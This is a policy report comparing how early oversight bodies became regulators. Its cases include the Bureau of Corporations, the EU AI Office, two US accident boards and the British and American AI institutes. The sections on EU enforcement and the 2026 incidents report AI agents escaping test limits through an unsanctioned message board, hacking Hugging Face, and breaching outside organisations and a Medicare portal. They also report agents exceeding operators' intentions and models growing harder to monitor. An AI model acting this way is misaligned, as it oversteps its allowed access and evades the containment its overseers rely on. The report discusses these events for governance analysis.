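Much of the work concerned railway freight rates, because a refiner that could ship oil more cheaply than its rivals could undersell them. A memorandum of 5 June by the Bureau of Corporations (1906) lists changes in petroleum rates across many eastern and southern states and California, which suggests how detailed the inquiry was. The bureau's report that year showed that railways had been giving Standard Oil secret low rates.

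According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2003), the report's recommendations became part of the Hepburn Act, the same 1906 law that let the railway commission set maximum rates, and the investigation helped the government prosecute Standard Oil. The FTC was marking its predecessor's centenary, so it had no reason to play down the report's effects. The public was already angry with the railways, and Congress would probably have passed some law without the report. The evidence about Standard Oil would have been harder to replace, because prosecutors would have had to collect it themselves.

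Cooperation did not last. A Chicago court convicted Standard Oil of accepting concessions from a railway, but an appeals court later overturned the verdict. The company complained publicly about the case, and the commissioner published an answer, which The Online Books Page lists among the bureau's reports in *More about United States. Bureau of Corporations*.

In 1911 the Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil to dismantle 33 affiliated companies, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. The bureau could not have imposed such an order itself. The order came five years after the bureau's report and required further work by prosecutors and judges.

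The same ruling led indirectly to the bureau's conversion. The court had held that the law prohibited only unreasonable restraints on trade, and many reformers feared that judges would now be lenient with monopolies. That year the Senate began an inquiry into what changes the law needed, which *A Brief History* treats as the groundwork for the FTC Act. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The FTC Tacks Into the Gale, Battening No Hatches* emphasises the politics, noting that Democrats won the House by a huge majority in 1910 and that control of big business was a leading issue by the 1912 election.

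Congress created the FTC in 1914 and empowered it to define and prevent "unfair competition", as EBSCO's *Federal Trade Commission Is Organized* explains. The same law abolished the Bureau of Corporations and transferred its employees, records and unfinished investigations to the new commission. Joseph Davies, the last commissioner of corporations, became the FTC's first chairman. A century later, the FTC still described its research as a direct descendant of the bureau's.

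### The EU AI Office

European politicians planned the AI Office's conversion into a regulator before the office existed. They reached political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023. The European Commission, the EU's executive, founded the office the next month, before the law was formally adopted, so that preparations could start as soon as possible. The Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) gave it the tasks of developing ways to evaluate general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, and investigating possible breaches of the coming rules. Its first officials were to come from the department that housed it.

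The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 but took effect in stages. Companies that provide general-purpose models had to follow its rules from August 2025, but the European AI Office could not enforce those rules until a year later, on 2 August 2026.

The office spent much of the interval helping companies prepare. It published guidelines and worked with the companies and others on a code of practice, which sets out how to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Mätzler, who represents companies that provide these models and so saw supervision from their side, called it "very cooperative" in this period in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's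 first requests for information*.

Meanwhile, the Commission had proposed postponing other parts of the Act. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, whose uses could seriously affect people's safety or rights, from 2 August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

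It did not change the August date for general-purpose models, but it gave the office more to supervise, including many AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. It also added investigatory powers, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports.

#### What the office can now do

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how the office's powers escalate, now running from asking questions to removing a model from the market. The office can first require a company to hand over documents and information. If those are not enough, or if the Act's scientific panel issues a formal alert about a serious risk, the office can evaluate the model itself. It may appoint independent experts and ask for access to the source code.

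If the Commission finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the danger, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for refusing information or access is 1% or €7.5 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, could face a fine of more than €9 billion at the 3% rate. The British institute has no comparable penalty for a company that declines a test.

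#### How ready it was

By the end of July 2026 the office had 145 staff, including 34 on its compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team. The Commission wanted 38 more people for enforcement in 2027 if the EU's budget allowed it. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that such a small staff should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Christoph notes that the campaign group Pour Demain recommended in a report that at least 160 people work on supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030.

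Other preparations finished late. The scientific panel of 60 independent experts had only recently held its first meeting when the powers began. By then, the office had appointed Alessandro Abate of Oxford University as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It had also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

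Some rules of procedure were still in draft in October. The draft covered how long the Commission has to impose a fine and how companies can see the evidence against them, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (Rijo, 2026). These rules matter because a company with good lawyers can contest a fine on procedure alone.

After two and a half years of notice, the office was still not a fully staffed regulator. But it had a code that most leading developers had signed, a safety team and a list of questions, and it used them quickly.

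#### Enforcement since August 2026

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. They went to several providers and covered security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, thought this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with actual incidents.

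Those incidents had happened during testing that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews story described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

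This is a small but clear example of what changes when an office like this becomes a regulator. Before August, it could have expressed disappointment and asked the companies again. Now a company that refuses or sends a misleading response risks a fine.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

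Bloomberg reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

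Four months without a fine does not mean the office has stalled. Christoph points out that after the Commission gained comparable duties over large online platforms in August 2023, it opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year.

The Act's wording could be a bigger obstacle than the pace. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers both companies' incidents, because it exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the office faced a kind of accident that the Act does not cover in its first summer with powers, despite having had years to prepare.

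The office also has to check the information it receives, because its power to demand answers is much less useful if it cannot tell whether they are true. In an open letter to EU leaders, Pour Demain and other groups warned that the Act's most demanding obligations rely on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as those about computing power and test results.

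Enforcement also provokes political opposition. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. The officials deciding on the first AI fines will know that a similar response is likely.

### How long conversion took, and what it did to the law

| Early body | Time until a regulator had the powers | What prompted the change |
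|---|---|---|
| Voluntary Licensing Authority | About 6 years | An inquiry's recommendation, then a long dispute in Parliament |
| Bureau of Corporations | About 12 years | A court ruling, a Senate inquiry and an election |
| EU AI Office | About 2½ years | A date in the AI Act |

The AI Office's short wait is weak evidence of how soon a body founded without a law would get one, because the main political decision came before the office did. The office neither sped up nor delayed the Act. The EU's approach shows that a legislature can decide a body's powers once and leave it time to prepare. Legislatures could write similar trigger clauses for other AI institutes, giving them new powers on a set date or when a stated event occurs. But they can also amend the date later. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules less than a week before they were due to apply, and could have postponed the office's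 powers too.

Within about three years of its founding, the Bureau of Corporations helped speed up a law that strengthened another agency, the railway commission. It had much less influence on when it became the FTC, because that depended on the courts and the voters. There is no clear sign that the bureau delayed the FTC's creation. Roosevelt preferred cooperation to orders, and he might have resisted a stronger regulator even if the bureau had not existed.

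The argument that weak bodies postpone law fits Britain's voluntary licensing authority better than it fits the bureau. Warnock had recommended a statutory regulator before the voluntary one existed, and the stopgap made the six-year wait for a statutory one easier to tolerate. However, Parliament was deeply divided over embryo research, which would have slowed any bill. When ministers published a framework for legislation, they left MPs to choose between licensed research and what amounted to a ban. Earlier votes suggested that four in five MPs thought an embryo should have full human rights, according to The Scientist's *UK embryo research law is now in embryo*.

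A law passed in 1985 might therefore have banned the research that the 1990 Act allowed under licence. Voluntary licensing gave scientists several years to show MPs what supervised research looked like, which may have affected the law's content as well as its timing. People who thought the research was wrong had good reason to resent the delay.

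## Which design features went with usefulness

If an agency's design affects how useful it is, the effect is not obvious. A real regulator took over the Voluntary Licensing Authority's work within six years, even though the Authority had no statute, very little money and no right to enter a clinic. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) despite its statute, professional staff and board split evenly between the parties.

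The table rates ten bodies on seven features that reformers often ask for. "Must be answered" means somebody has a duty to respond to the body's findings, though not to agree with them. "Access" means a right to evidence that does not depend on the goodwill of the people being examined. "Can publish" means the body can publish its findings without approval from a minister or a company. "Shared control" means rival parties or interests have guaranteed seats.

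| Body | Statute | Funds beyond a year | Must be answered | Access | Technical staff | Can publish | Shared control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Useful, then closed |
| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Used, still open |
| NIH recombinant DNA committee | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Useful, later stalled |
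| Voluntary Licensing Authority | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Converted |
| Bureau of Corporations | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Useful, then converted |
| EU AI Office before August 2026 | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Converted |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Useful |
| US AI institute | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Useful, then redirected, with signs of stalling |
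| US National Transportation Safety Board | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Useful |
| US Chemical Safety Board | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Stalled, then useful |

Several ratings are debatable. OTA is rated "partly" for access because its board could issue subpoenas but apparently never did. The NIH committee is rated "partly" for being answered because universities had to follow the guidelines, but NIH's director could reject the committee's advice.

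No single column in the table matches the outcomes. None of the ten bodies had firmly guaranteed funding for more than a year, so the table cannot show what such a guarantee would achieve. Comparing bodies that are alike in most respects is more informative, and the two in the last rows are the most alike.

### Two accident boards with almost the same law

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated American transport accidents since 1967. Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990 to investigate accidents at chemical plants, and modeled its structure, activities and authorities on the NTSB's, according to the U.S. Senate's *Clean Air Act Amendments Legislative History*. Neither board is an anticipatory body, because other agencies already regulated aircraft and chemical plants. But neither can order a company to change anything, and both have nearly every other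 advantage an AI institute might want.

Congress deliberately separated investigation from enforcement. It moved the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation in 1974 because the department's own regulation might have contributed to an accident. The senators who designed the Chemical Safety Board also argued that investigators who enforce rules tend to look for violations and neglect causes that broke no rule (quoted in the EPA Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Should Improve Its Recommendations Process*, 2012). This supports keeping an investigative body without enforcement power even after there is something to enforce.

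Both boards can compel access to evidence. Under the law set out in the Chemical Safety Board's *Legislative Authority*, the chemical board can subpoena witnesses and documents, and its investigators can enter the site of a fatal accident. The same law bars the use of the board's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information.

#### From an accident to a reply

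NTSB staff work out the probable cause of an accident and draft recommendations specific enough to check later. Board members vote on the reports of major accidents in public. They can also issue urgent recommendations during an investigation. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators soon found that a helicopter route ran too close to the path of planes using one of the runways, and the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations on 7 March. The transportation secretary acted on them immediately, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

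The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires the secretary of transportation to answer every NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days. The secretary must accept the recommendation, accept part of it or refuse it, and must give a timetable for anything the department will do and detailed reasons for any refusal. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations. The NTSB publishes the replies, and its members approve a rating of acceptable or unacceptable for each one. Closing a recommendation usually takes several years.

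The chemical board's recommendations go mainly to companies, trade associations and two regulators, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The regulators have 180 days to reply and must explain any refusal, but nobody punishes them for being late. EHS Today's *OSHA Misses Reactive Chemical Deadline* (2003) reported that both had broken the law by missing the deadline to answer recommendations on chemicals that can react violently, and that no penalty was likely. Companies have no duty to reply to either board.

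#### How often recipients did what the boards asked

| | Transportation board | Chemical board |
|---|---|---|
| Created | 1967 | 1990 |
| Started work | 1967 | 1998 |
| Staff | Roughly 400 | Just over 40 |
| Yearly budget | About $140 million | $14 million |
| Recommendations issued | More than 15,700 | 1,054 |
| Share of closed recommendations carried out | 82% | 87% (January 2017) |

The chemical board's 87% comes from the Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Statistics*, which record an acceptable result for 523 of 599 closed recommendations. Both rates are impressive for organisations that can't compel anyone, but they slightly overstate the boards' success because each board judges its own cases and the rates leave out open recommendations. When those are included, recipients had carried out about two thirds of all the recommendations each board had made, although the boards may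 not count recommendations in exactly the same way.

The chemical board also got better at following up on its recommendations. At the end of 2010, 37% of them were still open, and a quarter of those had been open for more than five years. The inspector general blamed weak internal procedures as well as slow regulators. The board did not set up a permanent office to pursue its recommendations until 2004, six years after it opened. By January 2017 the share still open was 24%, and it was 12% in a later count in the Chemical Safety Board's *RSS Feeds*.

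It is tempting to credit the duty to reply for these results, but the people who have that duty are not the ones who comply most. In 2025 the NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable. Federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard had received 36 of the first group and 7 of the second, an acceptance rate of 84%. The rate for everyone else, mostly organisations with no legal duty to answer, was 94%. (NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page gives lower totals for the same year, 67 and 9, without explaining the difference.)

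Regulators may do worse because the NTSB asks them for harder things. A new federal rule takes years and has to survive objections about its cost, while a manufacturer can rewrite a manual fairly quickly. After a seaplane crash killed ten people in Washington State in 2022, investigators found that a small locking ring was missing from the controls. The NTSB had no power over De Havilland Canada, the foreign company responsible for the aircraft's design, but the company revised its maintenance manual as the NTSB wanted. The manual now requires mechanics to fit a new ring whenever they disassemble or repair the part.

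A duty to reply does not make an unwilling regulator act. At the end of 2025, federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard had given unacceptable responses to 197 open recommendations. The Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only 5 of 81 recommendations, according to a journalism centre's count reported in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). In July 2026, six months after the NTSB's final report on the Reagan National collision made 50 recommendations, the agency's chairwoman complained that the country was "no closer" to closing many of the serious safety gaps (Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). She wanted Congress to step in, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026).

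The duty does make inaction easy to document. For InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air*, journalists analysed the NTSB's recommendations and found that nearly a quarter of those sent to the Federal Aviation Administration over 25 years had ended without acceptable action or been replaced by new ones after another crash. Nobody could do the same for the British AI institute, because neither the institute nor the developers publish a full list of what it asked for and what they did.

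#### Seven years without a chemical board

The most striking difference between the boards is that the chemical board did not open for more than seven years. The 1990 law required it to publish a report on hazard assessments within 18 months and another, on rules for preventing accidents, within two years. Both deadlines passed in 1992. The EPA was supposed to consider the second report before writing its accident-prevention rules for chemical plants, but it issued those rules in 1996, before the board opened.

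A lack of money explains much of the delay. The Clinton administration preferred to leave investigations to the EPA and OSHA, and Congress did not fund the board's operations until the 1998 budget. The NTSB had an easier start because it took over the Civil Aeronautics Board's accident investigators, who already had cases, methods and contacts. None of the seven features covers taking over an experienced staff, but this may explain more of the early difference between the two boards than anything in their laws.

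The chemical board has also struggled to keep its seats filled. In July 2021, when its chairperson was its only member, 22 labour, environmental, community and scientific groups wrote to her about their "growing concerns" over the board's ability to do its job (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Recommendations for Preventing Chemical Disasters*, 2021). By May 2026 it had two of its five members, while the NTSB had four of five at the end of 2025. Members of both boards serve five-year terms, but the law lets only NTSB members stay on until a successor takes over. A president can therefore slowly empty the chemical board by nominating nobody, without any change in the law.

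#### The chemical board in 2026

On 26 May 2026 a tank holding 900,000 gallons of caustic liquid ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. The chemical board sent a team. The board's investigations usually take six to 18 months, but its funding was guaranteed only until the end of September, and President Trump's budget proposed abolishing it (Sherwood (2026), in *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*). This was his sixth attempt since 2017. The White House said that the board's independence was unconstitutional and that the board duplicated the work of the EPA and OSHA. The argument about duplication is not limited to one party, since the Clinton administration also wanted those two agencies to do the work.

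Congress has refused each time so far. In January it gave the board $14 million for fiscal 2026 in a package that passed the Senate by 82 votes to 15 and the House by 397 to 28, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. The package covered several agencies, so the votes are weak evidence of support for the board itself. For fiscal 2027, a House committee's bill would keep the board's funding level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026). Meanwhile, the board depends on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Trapnell (2026) considered another temporary extension the most likely outcome.

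Some of the board's support comes from the industry it investigates. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, told Bloomberg Government that it was lobbying to keep the board because its reports had been a valuable resource (*Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*). TribLive reports that companies tend to adopt the board's guidance although they do not have to. Companies have a legitimate reason to want to know why a competitor's plant exploded. Their support could also be a sign of capture, but the council's lobbying is not evidence that the board softened a report.

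Daniel Carpenter's book on agency reputation, *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), helps to explain why this support matters. He compared the US Post Office and the departments of Agriculture and the Interior between 1862 and 1928, and found that agencies won freedom from politicians when many different groups came to believe the agencies could do something valuable that nobody else could. By that account, the most dangerous charge a small agency can face is that it duplicates others' work, because this undermines the belief that the agency is unique. The chemical board can answer that it is the only federal agency dedicated to investigating chemical disasters, and unions and chemical companies both have reasons to agree. When OTA faced the same charge in 1995, fewer kinds of people were willing to contradict it.

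Reputation is easy to misuse as an explanation, since one can always say that a surviving agency must have had a good one. The lobbying by the chemical companies is better evidence because it came before the outcome was known.

### Two offices that advised legislators

In 1989, members of the British Parliament who admired OTA used charitable donations to start the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST). Parliament began paying for it in 1993, at first for fixed periods of several years, and made it permanent in 2001. It has no basis in statute. Its board includes MPs and peers from different parties as well as outside scientists, and its small staff are best known for four-page briefings on subjects that may come before Parliament.

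OTA had a statute and closed, while POST survived without one. Both had shared control, technical staff and freedom to publish, so none of those features can explain the difference. POST was much cheaper, so closing it was a poor way to advertise a spending cut. Its briefings were also short enough for ordinary members to read and available to all of them, whereas OTA worked mainly for committee chairs.

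An agency must do more than survive to be useful. OTA's reports on lie detectors and on the Social Security Administration's computers appear to have changed what Congress did. It is harder to find a vote that was decided by one of POST's briefings, as one might expect of four-page summaries. POST may do a lot of good by helping members ask better questions, but there would be little record of that. Its history supports the idea that a small, widely used service lasts, but does not show that such a service can replace long studies.

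David Guston's theory of "boundary organizations" covers bodies like this, which sit between science and politics. In *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (2001), he argued that such a body needs participants from both sides, has to answer to both, and gives them a place to produce things that each can use. It is stable when scientists and politicians can both pursue their own purposes through it. OTA met most of these conditions. Experts sat on its panels, members of Congress sat on its board, and its reports served both. But the theory barely covers how many politicians need to find the body useful, and OTA's weakness was that too few of them found it useful.

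The theory is more helpful with AI. Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, is the kind of shared product Guston had in mind, because a government can use it to look for danger and a developer to improve a model. The institute's accountability is less balanced, since it reports to ministers and no board gives Parliament, independent scientists or the developers' critics a formal say in what it tests.

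#### What happened elsewhere in Europe

Other European parliaments borrowed the idea of OTA without copying its form. Norman Vig and Herbert Paschen's *Parliaments and Technology* (2000) compared several of their offices, which were far smaller than OTA and organised to suit each parliament. Since 1990, Germany's lower house, the Bundestag, has hired a research institute to run its office under contracts lasting several years, and members from the different party groups oversee the work. This arrangement of shared control and funding beyond one year has lasted.

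Critics of OTA complained that the public had too few ways to contribute to its studies, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The Danish Board of Technology, by contrast, became famous for conferences at which panels of ordinary citizens questioned experts. Yet Danish politicians still ended its public funding in the budget for 2012, and it carried on as a private foundation. Its international reputation evidently did not help much when they were looking for savings. Like OTA, the board had a statute, and both cases show that a law creating a body offers little protection against a legislature that stops paying for it.

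### Two AI institutes

The British and American AI institutes started in the same month, and neither had a statute or the power to require access. Only the British institute has kept its purpose and continued publishing.

Funding is the clearest difference in design between the British and American institutes. Britain's had about eight times the budget. When ministers founded it, they also said they would keep its yearly funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided it could show a continuing need. A later government could have broken that promise, but the institute's managers could cite it when recruiting specialists from companies, while their American counterparts could offer only the current year's budget.

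Politics is an equally good explanation. Both countries changed government soon after founding their institutes. Labour agreed with the Conservatives about what the British institute was for, but the Trump administration disagreed with the Biden administration about the American one. The British institute has therefore never had to withstand a new government that disagreed with its purpose, which the American institute failed to do.

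Comparing the chemical board with the American AI institute is a better test of what a statute can do. The Trump administration inherited both small bodies and disliked both as they stood. It gave the AI institute a new name and purpose on its own, but it has had to ask Congress to abolish the chemical board, which was still investigating accidents in 2026 under the mission Congress wrote in 1990. The board's age and its supporters in industry probably helped it in Congress, but they would not have stopped a cabinet member from rewriting its purpose if the law had allowed it.

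A statute therefore seems to protect a body's purpose from the executive, though it does not make a president fill the senior posts.

### The limits of these comparisons

Seven features that a body can have or lack produce 128 possible combinations, and ten cases cover at most ten. The features also tend to occur together. The accident boards have a statute, access power, a right to a reply and freedom to publish, so we can't tell which of these produced their good results. Rost had the same problem comparing six ways of governing AI. The most capable systems had the weakest institutions, and with only six cases Rost could not separate the effect of the technology from the effect of the design. Rost also warned that a second analyst might reasonably rate borderline cases differently, which is true of several entries in the table of ten bodies.

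Most of these bodies are well known, which biases the sample. OTA is famous because its closure angered scientists, and the NTSB because it appears on television after plane crashes. An advisory committee that met for two years, wrote a report that nobody read and then dissolved would leave too little for historians to study. There may be many such committees, and some may have had excellent designs.

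The accident boards' usefulness is also easier to detect, because their recommendations go to named recipients and they keep a public record of the results. An office like POST may influence hundreds of small decisions that nobody counts. A duty to reply to its recommendations can therefore make a body look more useful than other bodies even if it has no more influence.

An agency's usefulness may also be the cause of its features rather than the result. Governments give money to organisations that have already impressed them, so the British institute's large budget could be a result of its success as much as a cause. Talented staff also prefer to work where others have done well. Powers written into a founding law are less open to this objection. Before the chemical board had investigated anything, Congress gave it the right to enter a site and demand a reply, so the board cannot have earned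 those rights through its performance.

### A ranking

**Technical staff** have the best record of any design feature. In each of the three main pairs, the body with more specialists has achieved more. The NTSB has about ten times the chemical board's staff and has issued about seven times as many recommendations a year. OTA had clearer effects on legislation than POST, and the better-funded British AI institute has published more than the American one. The main exception is the Voluntary Licensing Authority, which led to a regulator despite having almost no staff, though Warnock's committee had already done much of the thinking. Specialists improve the quality of an agency's work, but they did not protect OTA from politicians.

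**Assured access** comes next, although the support for it comes from events, since no pair compares a body that has it with a similar one that lacks it. The mill's owner in Longview had no legal right to keep the chemical board's investigators out, while the British AI institute lost early access to American models in September 2026 because of a White House request. Access matters most when a company holds the evidence. POST can do without it because most of what it needs is in scientific journals, but the NTSB could not investigate a crash from journals.

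**Freedom to publish** is the third feature. Both accident boards and both parliamentary offices had it, and the American AI institute became much less useful to outsiders when it stopped publishing. But part of that link is true by definition, since not publishing is one of the signs of stalling. The Bureau of Corporations is a counterexample. Roosevelt decided what it could release, and its report on Standard Oil still led to prosecutions because he wanted people to read it. A body without this freedom can do well under a sympathetic leader, but it has little recourse if the leader is unsympathetic.

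**Funding beyond one year** would rank higher if it were clearer whether it leads to usefulness or results from it. POST and the British AI institute had some assurance of it and lasted or grew, while OTA and the American institute did not. But the NTSB has managed on yearly budgets for almost six decades. A small or unpopular body probably needs longer funding more than one whose work the public sees on the news.

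**A statute** ranks fifth because it so often failed to guarantee that a body would open or survive. The chemical board had one but did not open for seven years, statutes did not save OTA or the Danish board, and POST has operated without one. A statute's protection against redirection is valuable, but the benefit shows only when a government attacks the body.

**A duty to reply** has not made American transport regulators comply more often than companies that have no such duty. But it adds little burden, and it turns a quiet refusal into a dated document with reasons that a journalist or legislator can challenge. The AI institutes would gain more from this than boards that already publish everything, because the institutes mostly give their advice to developers in private.

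**Shared control** is last. OTA and POST both had it but only POST survived, and the British AI institute has been useful without it. The NTSB is some evidence in its favor, since by law no more than three of its five members can come from one party. The chemical board has no such rule and has had more trouble with empty seats, but that could equally be because NTSB members can stay on after their terms end. Shared control did help OTA earn a reputation for fairness among Republicans, several of whom tried to save it. The British AI institute has not needed such support, because the opposition party that came to power in 2024 already wanted to keep it.

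## Which powers to give the AI institutes, and whether to the same body

The two American accident boards can work without enforcement power because other agencies regulate aircraft and chemical plants. AI institutes could do the same if another body enforced rules on frontier models. A few governments have begun to enforce such rules, but neither Britain nor the US federal government has a law written specifically for frontier models.

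### What governments can already enforce

| Law | Starts | Main duties of developers | Enforcer | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Document models, and reduce serious risks from the most capable | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
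| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Assess and reduce risks from models trained with the most computing power | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

California and New York rely on disclosure. Neither requires official approval before a model is released or gives officials a right to test it. Californian developers send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. South Korea promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

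California's definition of a critical incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might fit neither description.

### How the incidents of 2026 changed the demands

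In July, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, the chair of the Commons science committee said in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The country's government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

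Testing before release could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the break-in happened during a test. It therefore strengthened the case for rules on how developers contain models inside their own companies. The Medicare breach strengthened the case for compulsory reporting, since a government cannot respond to an intrusion it hasn't heard about. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes growing pressure on British ministers to legislate as reports also emerged of agents attacking government bodies in the United States and Canada.

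The British institute also had an agent exceed its operators' intentions. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, listed it with OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that had reported such incidents. Any rules on containment should therefore cover government testers as well as companies.

British politicians asked for several powers that September. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a new oversight body "with teeth", according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). In its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee dealt mainly with discrimination, privacy and redress, and complained that no single body coordinates AI regulation. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers supported a ban on superintelligence,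 meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

The government rejected the ban. It also rejected an emergency "kill switch", arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people elsewhere could still use it, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That is a good argument against relying on a British switch to prevent a worldwide catastrophe, but a weaker one against using it to prevent ordinary harms, because a country can protect its own hospitals from an unsafe product that remains on sale abroad.

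### Would a regulator lose the companies' trust?

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued for keeping the AI institute out of enforcement in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with people from industry, academia and civil society. The paper recommended establishing the institute in law, independent of ministers, but warned that making it a regulator would undermine the trust that helps it work with companies. One model was the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on health data and leaves enforcement to the Information Commissioner.

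The paper accepted that a separate AI regulator might eventually be necessary, and that ministers might hold some powers in the meantime. It also concluded that the frontier models of 2024 were not dangerous enough to justify restrictive rules. Mythos and the agent incidents have made that conclusion out of date, but the argument about trust doesn't depend on it.

The campaign group ControlAI would turn the institute into the regulator. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences. Developers would need one to train a model using more than 10^25 calculations, and data centres would need another if they could perform more than 10^17 calculations a second. A third would cover applications built on licensed models. A new board could order the shutdown of a model or application.

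The data centre threshold is low. A centre just above it would have to run at full speed for 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the training threshold. ControlAI would also ban AI systems from improving other AI systems, a practice the leading developers already rely on.

ControlAI says its plan builds on the government's promise to put the institute on a statutory basis. But a statute does not have to include enforcement power, and the Tony Blair Institute wanted one that left it out.

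Fear of punishment can discourage people from reporting mistakes. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a scheme for pilots to report hazards and near misses. A year later it had NASA collect the reports instead, so that pilots would not have to send them to the body that could suspend their licences. The FAA kept its enforcement powers. This supports having confidential reports go to a body that cannot punish, which a government can do while still having a regulator.

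The EU's AI Office is a closer comparison because it deals with the same companies as the British institute. Developers are wary of it because it is a regulator, yet OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their incidents. Enforcement power may have made the companies more guarded, but it also let the office demand what they left out.

An institute without enforcement power may still not get access, as the British institute found in September 2026. A British law might not have secured access either, so the episode is weak evidence for regulation.

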